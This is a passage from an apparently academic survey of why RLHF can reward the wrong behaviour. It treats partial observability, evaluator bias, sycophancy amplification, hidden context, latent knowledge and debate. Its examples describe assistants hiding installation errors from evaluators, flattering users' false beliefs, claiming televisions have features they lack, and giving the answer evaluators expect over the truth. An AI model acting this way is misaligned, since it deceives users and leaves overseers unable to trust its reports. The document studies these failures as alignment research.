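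Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the incomplete objective then always misses the best state. In the example, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64, so the residual loss is 2.39 from any starting point. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every achievable state that minimises it would be worse than the present one. The example meets this condition at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

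Minimal Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the optimiser minimises every omitted feature and the condition rules out any best world where all those features are at their minimum. It still distinguishes failing to reach the best outcome from producing one worse than doing nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective repeatedly. At each stage, the system would trade off the attribute that currently matters most for the resources it takes against the one that matters least, and hold the others constant. They proved that this reaches the best state under suitable assumptions. Neth objects that people would have to be able to measure every attribute, and if they could, they would hardly need an incomplete objective.

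### Is the neglect inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI and draw a much stronger conclusion. They describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", regardless of the training method.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. People give quality i the weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each quality it covers the weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if the weights were

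λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured quality

The number λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than people's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang assume that λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and conclude that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities and true value is lost.

Suppose there are two qualities, one measured and one unmeasured, and all the weights are 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort.

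| λ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Much of the conclusion is built into the formula for the weights, since any λ above 0 shifts weight away from unmeasured qualities. Perfect training on the evaluation corresponds to λ = 1, where those qualities are neglected completely, but the proposition excludes this case.

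Even so, a loss does not always follow. Suppose each quality equals log(1 + effort), the agent has one unit of effort, and people care three times as much about the measured quality. Putting all the effort into the measured quality is then best for people too. The proposition as stated therefore needs a further condition, that the best allocation for people includes some effort on the unmeasured quality.

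The fixed budget also limits what the result means, because the proposition compares the agent only with an ideal one that has the same budget. If training raised total effort from 100 to 400, an agent with λ = 0.5 would achieve a value of 26.8, almost twice what an undistorted agent achieves with 100. Some failures also have little to do with effort. For example, the museum's assistant invents stories, but not to avoid the work of admitting ignorance.

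The model also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve another. Suppose instead that an answer takes both research and writing. Its measured quality is the smaller of the two efforts, and its unmeasured quality is the square root of their product. An equal split of effort maximises both, so even λ = 1 causes no loss. Wang and Huang acknowledge that related qualities weaken the distortion, but claim that some neglect remains unless the correlation is perfect. In this example there is no neglect, even though the two qualities differ whenever the efforts are unequal.

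A single overall score can cover more than one dimension of quality, though Wang and Huang argue that it can't. For example, maximising the sum of the two qualities in the table gives the ideal split of 50 and 50. The result depends on whether the score responds to each quality in the right proportion.

The same objection applies to their prediction for agents that use tools. They argue that pairs of tools create new qualities to check, so 10 tools could create 55 qualities and 100 tools 5,050. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than this, the share of qualities checked approaches zero. That share doesn't measure lost value, because an unchecked quality may matter little or improve along with a checked one. The argument does show a loss when a score omits a quality that deserves effort and competes with the qualities the score rewards.

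### Biases that evaluators share

A score can also include every quality but weigh some of them wrongly. People who read every word may still prefer an agreeable, confident or long answer to a correct one.

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues examined existing human comparisons and found a preference for responses that match the user's views. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. The reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements far more. Fitting reward models more closely to people's judgements could therefore correct much of the preference for jargon, but it would preserve the preference for agreement.

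The evidence on length is more mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, people tended to favour the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. A longer answer may also be better because it contains more information, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on mathematics answers that vary in length but not in correctness. It found that an older model rewarded verbosity, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise it. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly defines confidence bias as a preference for assertive language even when it does not reflect correctness.

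Optimisation can turn a modest bias into a dominant behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that raises reward but penalises distance from the starting model. Done perfectly, this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(b × reward), where b is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 higher than every correction. After perfect training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time if b = 1, 97 per cent if b = 5, and always if there is no penalty.

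A reward that favours corrections on average can still produce this result. Suppose every correction scores 1, and answers that agree with the user score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 3. Weak optimisation makes agreement less common, but strong optimisation makes it more common, because the highest-scoring answers all agree. A later section covers how sycophantic trained models are in practice.

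Asking more people does not remove a bias they share, and it can make the result more reliably wrong. Suppose a correction is truly worth 1 more than an agreeable answer, but every rater overvalues agreement by 1.5. Each rater then prefers the agreeable answer with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and a majority of 101 independent raters chooses it about 99 per cent of the time.

Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of a larger panel. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average of n ratings is

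0.2 + 0.8/n

This is 0.28 with 10 raters and 0.20 with 10,000. No number of these raters can do better than five fully independent ones. Raters with different biases may help if their biases offset each other.

Removing one known bias can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models rely on several features, such as length, that carry some real information about quality. In one experiment it reports, methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. According to the paper's subtitle, correcting for a single feature can also redirect optimisation pressure.

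### Raters who want different things

Pooled judgements can mislead even when every rater reports their own preferences accurately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain 10. Including it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average, but four comparisons in five favour leaving it out, so training teaches the assistant to omit it.

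Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model *hidden context*. Here it is the rater's income. They proved that standard reward learning, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. This count, which comes from a voting rule, measures how often people prefer an option but not how much they gain from it.

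The result can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose an assistant can give a technical, simple or very short answer but cannot tell which kind of user is asking.

| Answer | Value to specialists (60% of raters) | Value to beginners (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Simple | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Very short | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

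A majority prefers the technical answer to each of the others, and it has the highest average value. But everyone prefers the simple answer to the very short one, which gives the simple answer the highest Borda count. Training selects the simple answer, and the residual loss is 4.6. If nobody had compared the very short answer with the others, training would have selected the technical one.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the specialists falsely ranked the simple answer last, its Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and the technical answer would win. In this case the lie raises average value, but the same tactic could lower it if another group used it.

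Differences between raters do not always distort the learned ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it matches the ranking by average value if the variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option, under mild conditions on its shape. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grant vary with income. Adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 80–20 split. The split would be the same if the low-income students gained 2 instead of 10, even though leaving the information out would then be better on average.

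The analysis so far uses average value as the standard, which is a choice about whose interests count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if a small group held extreme ones.

They also tested the problem on a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. Training only on the harmlessness comparisons reduced this to 3.7 per cent, but the resulting model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

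Their alternative learns a range of possible scores for each response, which shows where the raters' aims conflict. Scoring each response by a pessimistic estimate from that range cut the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. This guards against responses that one group of raters would strongly reject, but not against a mistake that all the raters make.

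## What more feedback cannot reveal

Standard RLHF fails in the installation examples partly because it treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. A learner that knew what the evaluator assumes about unseen events could correct for this by treating each choice as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much such a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

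### Return functions that fit the same feedback

Take the tidy-looking floor again, which the evaluator thinks 75 per cent likely to be clean and scores at 8.5. If a visibly dirty floor is worth 0, comparisons between the two reveal this score. The learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, so it can write

0.75 × G(clean) + 0.25 × G(hidden dirt) = 8.5

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values solve it besides the true pair in the first row of the table.

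| Return of a clean floor | Return of a floor with hidden dirt | Judged return | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8.5 | Clean properly |
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Either |
| 7 | 13 | 8.5 | Hide the dirt |

An evaluator with any of these values would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if it would produce exactly the choice probabilities the learner observes. With more comparisons, the learner could estimate the 8.5 more precisely but could never separate the two values behind it. If the learner settles on the last row, perfect training selects the policy that hides the dirt, with a residual loss of 6.

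One of the two matrices in the general result, B, holds the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the return function G gives the judged return of every observation sequence. The *kernel* of B, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every judged return unchanged. Lowering the return of a clean floor by 1 and raising that of hidden dirt by 3 is one such change, because 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0.

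The other matrix, Γ, turns rewards for single states into returns for whole trajectories by adding them up, with discounting. Its *image*, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Lang and colleagues proved that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant and ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets. They call ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*.

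The proof uses the fact that choice probabilities determine the differences between judged returns, so B·G̃ and B·G can differ only by a constant c. The beliefs in each row of B sum to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to every judged return. Therefore B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant all come from rewards for states. Conversely, adding a member of the ambiguity to G changes no judged return and therefore no choice probability.

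If the evaluator sees and recognises every trajectory, ker B contains only zero, and comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, as in the fully observed case. But if observations are deterministic and some trajectories produce the same observations, there are fewer observation sequences than trajectories, so ker B contains nonzero elements. Only the restriction to im Γ can then remove the ambiguity.

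In the NumPy example, a quiet success looks the same as stopping after Python, but the learner can still work out the return of each. Trying to install NumPy without Python fails visibly, and comparing that attempt with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount to the return of a visible failure after Python gives the return from stopping after Python. The learner can then use the average of the two returns to solve for the return of a quiet success.

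The CUDA example has no such remedy. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the option that discards errors, so feedback determines only the average of the rewards for these two cases. Suppose the evaluator thinks both explanations of a successful log are equally likely. Rewards of 9 for a success with normal logging and 11 for a success with errors hidden then fit the feedback as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. If the installation succeeds half the time and a hidden failure earns 1 less than a visible one, the wrong rewards give an expected reward of 3 for normal logging and 3.5 for hiding errors. The learner therefore hides errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

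In general, the ambiguity can allow any amount of loss. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

### Testing a learner that knows the beliefs

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in simulations of both installation tasks. They fitted the rewards once on the standard assumption that the evaluator sees everything and once with the true belief matrix. The table adds the residual loss, calculated from the values in the earlier examples.

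| Task | Standard RLHF | Loss | Observation-aware RLHF | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time, p_H = 0.5 | Hides errors | 0.5 | Hides errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten, p_H = 0.9 | Attempts with normal logging | 3.5 | Stops after the driver | 0 |
| NumPy, trusting evaluator (p_D = 0.9) | Stops after Python | 2 | Default logging | 0 |
| NumPy, distrustful evaluator (p_D = 0.1) | Verbose logging | 0.5 | Default logging | 0 |

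Knowing the evaluator's beliefs fixed three of the four cases. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy fixes, because some ambiguity remains in the CUDA task whatever the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues attribute the successful CUDA fix to luck. Ten training runs all produced the same policy, so the luck was in which of the compatible rewards this fitting method reached.

In that lucky case, the learner has corrected for the mistake, but the evaluator still underrates stopping by 5.4. If a developer showed both policies to the same evaluator, the right one would score −4.4 and the wrong one −2.5, so the correction would appear to have failed. Developers therefore need another way to test whether an observation-aware system works.

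### When the learner is slightly wrong about the evaluator

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how fast small mistakes in B grow. Lang and colleagues proved a limit for cases without ambiguity. If the learner's version of B is wrong by at most a sufficiently small amount ρ, and it infers the return function G̃ that fits the feedback best, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The bars denote the size of a function or a matrix. Q doesn't depend on ρ, so halving the error in the beliefs halves the upper bound on the error in the returns. This also limits the residual loss, because small errors in the returns of trajectories lead to only small errors in the values of policies.

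However, Q can be very large. It is a degree-five polynomial, and one of its inputs grows without limit as different return functions come closer to producing the same judged returns.

Suppose the evaluator judges photographs of tidy-looking floors, which are sharp or blurred at random. The evaluator gives the floor a 90 per cent chance of being clean after a sharp photograph and 20 per cent after a blurred one. The judged returns are 9.4 and 5.2. The returns differ by 4.2 and the beliefs by 0.7, so a clean floor must be worth 4.2/0.7 = 6 more than one with hidden dirt. The learner can work this out by comparing the two kinds of photograph, even though neither shows the dirt. If it wrongly takes the beliefs to be 89 and 21 per cent, it gets 4.2/0.68 ≈ 6.2, which is close enough.

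Now suppose the true beliefs are 76 and 75 per cent. The judged returns are 8.56 and 8.50, and the correct calculation is 0.06/0.01 = 6. A learner that swaps the two beliefs is again off by only one percentage point on each, but it gets 0.06/(−0.01) = −6 and concludes that people prefer hidden dirt. So even without ambiguity, a small error about the evaluator's beliefs can reverse the learned preference if the evaluator reacts in nearly the same way to different observations.

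### Replacing exact beliefs with features

No one could write down B for a real person, because people don't form beliefs about complete histories. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré instead describe trajectories by features that people care about. A trajectory's return is the sum of the amounts of each feature it contains, each multiplied by the weight the evaluator gives that feature. The evaluator guesses these amounts and judges the return by applying the same weights to the guesses. This model also covers evaluators who see everything but fail to understand it.

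One of their examples concerns a coding assistant whose code is scored on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the true weights are −5, −2, 1 and 3, respectively. An evaluator scores four pieces of code. One is valid but has a vulnerability, which the evaluator misses, so it scores 3. If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any of the four, the scores contain no information about the weight on vulnerabilities. A learner could set that weight to +5, still reproduce every score, and train an assistant to write insecure code.

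This changes if the feedback includes even one piece of valid code whose vulnerability the evaluator notices. That code scores −2, which is 5 less than the code whose vulnerability the evaluator missed, so the weight must be −5. The learner can then correct the score of the code with the missed vulnerability from 3 to −2, provided it can find that vulnerability on its own.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete whenever the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes are present in the various observations. An evaluator can therefore miss many instances of a problem but must recognise some instance of each kind. If evaluators never notice a kind of harm, this method cannot address it, however much feedback they give.

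The learner does not need the evaluator's own list of features or an exact account of the evaluator's beliefs if it has a complete belief model that *covers* the true one. A belief model covers the true model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, it has weights of its own that give the same return for every trajectory and the same judged return for every observation. Its features can be entirely different. Lang and Forré proved that any weights of a complete covering model that reproduce the evaluator's scores give the true return function.

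Coverage and completeness conflict, because a more flexible model covers more evaluators but its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. If the model allows a separate reward for pressing in each arrangement of hand and button, it can assign 1 to one arrangement and −1 to its mirror image. The evaluator cannot tell these two arrangements apart, and their rewards cancel out in every judgement. A model that requires mirror images to have the same reward still covers this evaluator and leaves no ambiguity, but that requirement relies on knowledge about people's values that the feedback did not supply.

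Coverage holds if a single linear translation turns the model's features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, because other researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly there. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, a developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

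The second model has to share the evaluator's blind spots. If it detects the vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the learner receives a score of 3 for code represented as vulnerable and learns that vulnerabilities are acceptable, as happens in standard RLHF. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal the most speculative, because a model that imitates a person in its output may not do so in its internal representations. Using comparisons instead of scores weakens the guarantee further, since the missing constant can distort the inferred returns when the total amount of features varies. Lang and Forré offer no experiments, so the proposal identifies the property a substitute for B would need but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

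### Errors of unknown direction

All of these corrections need outside knowledge of how the evaluator goes wrong. Lang and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, we cannot learn this from the same choices that reveal the evaluator's values. They attribute the result to Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

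The Boltzmann formula contains a simple instance. An evaluator's choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in returns. If β might be negative, an evaluator who tends to pick the worse option and has the opposite values would make identical choices:

β × (G(s) − G(s′)) = (−β) × (−G(s) − (−G(s′)))

The same problem arises with everyday behaviour. Somebody who buys cigarettes every day might enjoy smoking and choose well, or hate smoking and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to find the right one, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. For example, "picks the option with the lowest value" is hardly longer than "picks the option with the highest value". Ruling out such explanations requires an assumption about people, such as that they usually choose what is good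 for them.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for agents whose reward signal may differ from the true reward. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. In one world, the true reward is R and the signal is accurate. In another, the true reward is 1 − R, but a fault reverses every signal, so the agent still receives R. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both worlds.

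Suppose the best policy earns an average of 0.9 per step under R and the worst earns 0.1. An agent that earns v under R loses 0.9 − v if R is the true reward and v − 0.1 if the true reward is the reverse of R. These losses add up to 0.8, so the agent loses at least 0.4 in one of the two worlds. The worst possible agent would lose 0.8. In general, if the reward can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can bring its worst-case loss below half that of the worst agent. The theorem covers every possible fault, including bizarre ones, so it shows that a better guarantee requires some limit on the errors. It doesn't show that real evaluators are this unreliable.

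Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how much feedback it takes to overcome biased judgements, again by comparing two worlds. Evaluators are biased on a fraction α of cases, the hard ones. The worlds differ only in which action is better in those cases. The evaluator picks the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The paper's theorem states that, after n comparisons, every learner still loses at least

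(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

in one of the worlds. Here γ is the value at stake in the hard cases, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.08, and after 1,000 comparisons the limit has fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of γ.

The proof does not fit the problem it describes. Suppose the hard cases offer actions A and B. In one world, A is better and the evaluator picks the better action 60 per cent of the time. In the other, B is better and the evaluator picks the better action only 40 per cent of the time. The evaluator picks A 60 per cent of the time in both worlds, so they produce the same distribution of labels and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the same value is at stake in both, every learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, even with unlimited feedback.

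Gaikwad's calculation instead assumes that the evaluator picks A 60 per cent of the time in one world and 40 per cent in the other. This evaluator is right more often than not in both worlds, so its errors are ordinary noise and the limit shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

The same slip affects the proposed remedy. Gaikwad argues that an oracle identifying the hard cases would let a learner reduce its loss to η with about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) comparisons. This works if the errors are noise. If the evaluators are biased, the learner can use the oracle to find where to distrust the majority, but it also needs to know which way the errors lean to decide whether to reverse the majority's answer. If they lean the same way in every hard case, one independently verified answer to a hard case is enough to determine the direction.

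### Predicting the evaluator instead of the truth

An AI system may learn what mistakes its evaluator makes even if its developers never find out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how training affects the system's use of that knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its questioners cannot observe. In the paper's model, the system answers a question and receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. A system that always gives the answer the evaluator will judge correct is an *evaluation simulator*.

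Suppose a visitor asks the museum's assistant when the town hall opened. The assistant has read archive records that establish the date was 1871, but 95 per cent of the staff who might judge the answer believe a local legend that it was 1869. The expected reward is 0.95 for answering 1869 and at most 0.05 for answering 1871.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. If only 40 per cent of the staff believed the legend and the rest knew the right date, the true answer would earn 0.6 and honesty would be optimal. Random mistakes do no harm in this model as long as the truth remains the evaluator's most likely answer.

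By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. Much of this follows from the definitions. An agent is "robustly capable" if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on every distribution considered, and the agent is rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator. So an agent that did not give the evaluator's most likely answer would not be robustly capable.

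The more substantial claim is that the agent believes something else. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. A system that had only learned to predict the staff's answers might have no belief about the town hall, or share their mistake. In either case, it would answer 1869 without being dishonest in this sense.

The proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt to exclude this. The theorem shows that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes must have learned an accurate causal model. One condition is that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else its reward depends on. Getting from an accurate model to a correct belief also requires that the agent's observations leave no doubt about the truth. The formal statement of Theorem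 5.1 assumes only capability on a training distribution, so its claim about belief needs stronger premises than it lists.

This matters for the ideal case, in which training and use involve the same situations. Perfect optimisation then guarantees that the assistant gives the answer the staff are most likely to approve, but not that it holds an accurate belief, because it never has to perform well under other conditions. Theorem 5.2, by contrast, depends on a change of distribution. If the evaluator is never wrong in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

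Theorem 5.1 sets no minimum on the loss. An agent counts as dishonest if it gives one dishonest answer, and a single local legend is enough for that. The remaining loss depends on how often visitors ask about the legend and how much the answer matters. The theorem also applies only when the reward is the evaluator's uncorrected verdict. A learner with information about the legend could reward the answer 1871 instead.

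Visitors get the wrong date whether or not the assistant has worked out the right one, so the residual loss is the same in both cases. But if the assistant has an accurate belief, developers can look for a way to extract it, whereas if it has learned only what the staff will say, developers have to find the right date somewhere else.

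## Changing what the evaluator knows

In the CUDA example, where an assistant installs software, the evaluator makes mistakes because a silent log can mean either that the assistant stopped early or that it failed and hid the error. More feedback of the same kind doesn't show which happened, but the evaluator could learn how the assistant behaves, wait to see the consequences, or get help from other AI systems.

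### Knowing the policy

If the assistant always attempts the installation and always hides errors, every silent log is a hidden failure. An evaluator who knows this scores a silent log at −5 instead of −2. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the judged value of hiding errors then falls from 4.5 to

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0

Honest installation is still worth 3.5, so training selects it.

Lang and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the evaluator knows the policy and the workings of the environment, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy. The evaluator's beliefs, written B^π because they now depend on the policy, satisfy

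Σ P^π(o) B^π(s | o) = P^π(s), summed over all observation sequences o

If we average the evaluator's beliefs over everything the policy might show them, we get the true probability of each trajectory. The average judged return therefore equals the true expected return.

Individual judgements can still be far off. An evaluator who sees no log, but knows that the assistant installs CUDA honestly, scores every attempt at 3.5. That is 7.5 too low for a success and 7.5 too high for a failure, so the errors cancel on average.

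Telling the evaluator the policy solves even the version in which the installation succeeds only one time in ten. No fixed level of suspicion led training to the best policy in that version. An evaluator who knows the policy gives stopping, attempting honestly and hiding errors their true values. To do this, they must score a silent log at 1 if it comes from an assistant that stops and at −5 if it comes from one that hides errors. Somebody therefore has to tell the evaluator which policy produced each log, and update them whenever training changes the policy.

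Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Knowing the policy removes evaluator error only for an evaluator who can calculate the policy's expected return without watching it. Such an evaluator could pick the best policy directly, so feedback would be unnecessary.

### Correct beliefs about the usual behaviour

A more realistic evaluator learns from experience what a silent log usually means, but does not notice when the assistant departs from its usual policy. It judges the usual policy correctly on average but may misjudge every other policy.

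Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed a similar situation in the labour market. A manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and random noise. Employers see only the output, and pay the manager in advance for the output they expect. The manager therefore has no reason to work except to look talented and earn more later. Employers understand this, so they subtract the effort they expect from output before they estimate talent.

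Suppose that talent and noise are equally uncertain at first, so employers credit half of any surprise in the first period's output to talent. An extra unit of effort in that period raises the next wage by 1/2. It raises the following wages by 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, because employers average over a longer record. If effort a costs the manager a²/2, and four more periods lie ahead, the manager chooses

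a = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 1.28

The efficient level is 1, where the burden of one more unit of effort equals the value of what it produces. Employers expect 1.28 and subtract it, so the extra effort doesn't fool them. But a manager who cut back to 1 would produce 0.28 less than employers expect and would look less talented. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. If the effort produces nothing, all of it is wasted, as when students work for grades that only signal their ability.

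Career concerns can also be useful. If talent keeps changing and the manager does not discount the future, effort in Holmstrom's model settles at the efficient level. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

When the installation succeeds one time in ten, the evaluator's expectations and the assistant's behavior also change in response to each other. In the table, the evaluator first expects the assistant to stop after installing the driver (p_H = 0) and later expects it to hide errors (p_H = 1).

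| After installing the driver | True value | Judged value if the evaluator expects stopping | Judged value if the evaluator expects hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | 2 | −3.4 |

Training moves an assistant away from the best policy, stopping, even if it starts there. The evaluator interprets every silent log as a sensible decision to stop, so hiding errors scores 2 and training switches to it. Once the evaluator has learned that silent logs now come from hiding errors, the honest attempt scores highest and training switches to that.

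The process can then stabilize. Honest attempts never produce a silent log, so the evaluator gets no evidence that would correct their suspicion of silent logs. They value the honest attempt exactly right, yet the residual loss is 3.5. They now underrate stopping by 6 instead, and the assistant no longer tries it. If the evaluator's suspicion fades, hiding errors becomes attractive again and the cycle restarts.

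### Waiting for the consequences

A customer may be happy when a shopping assistant recommends an 8K television, but less happy when the television arrives and isn't 8K. *RLHS* proposes collecting feedback after the television arrives. It calls the customer's expectation at the end of the conversation the *foresight value*, which the assistant can raise by what it says. The *hindsight value* depends on what happens after the customer acts on the advice.

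Letting real people suffer from bad advice would be slow and unethical, so the method simulates the results. A language model predicts what the customer does and how it turns out, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback.

The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. For each request, the assistant saw a table describing three options by price and eight features. The customer could not see the table and had to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and evaluator and simulated the outcomes. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

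True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

With immediate feedback on the shopping task, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. Simulated hindsight also improved both measures in an online study with human participants.

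The researchers leave the assistant's sales talk out of the simulator's prompt, so it can't make the simulator's predictions more optimistic. But the assistant can still be rewarded for recommending products that the simulator overrates. Suppose a working television is worth 1 and a faulty one −1. Brand A fails 40 per cent of the time, but the simulator predicts 5 per cent. Brand B fails 10 per cent of the time, and the simulator predicts this correctly. The simulated values are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so training selects A. A's true value is 0.2, which is 0.6 less than B's.

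Hindsight also helps only with consequences the evaluator eventually learns about. A customer who learns that the television works may never learn that a cheaper one would have been as good. A visitor who leaves the museum with the wrong date for the town hall will probably be just as satisfied a year later. Waiting for real outcomes therefore reduces evaluator error but leaves the errors those outcomes don't reveal, while simulating the outcomes replaces some of the evaluator's error with errors in the simulator.

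### Letting AI systems argue

Sometimes the evidence is available but there is too much for one person to check. In *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who won. Each system earns reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. One system writes the code, and a second, the critic, claims that a particular function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a library call, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

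Narrowing quickly reduces what the judge has to check. If a calculation has a million steps and each round cuts the disputed part to a tenth, six rounds leave a single step. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that one of them argues for the truth.

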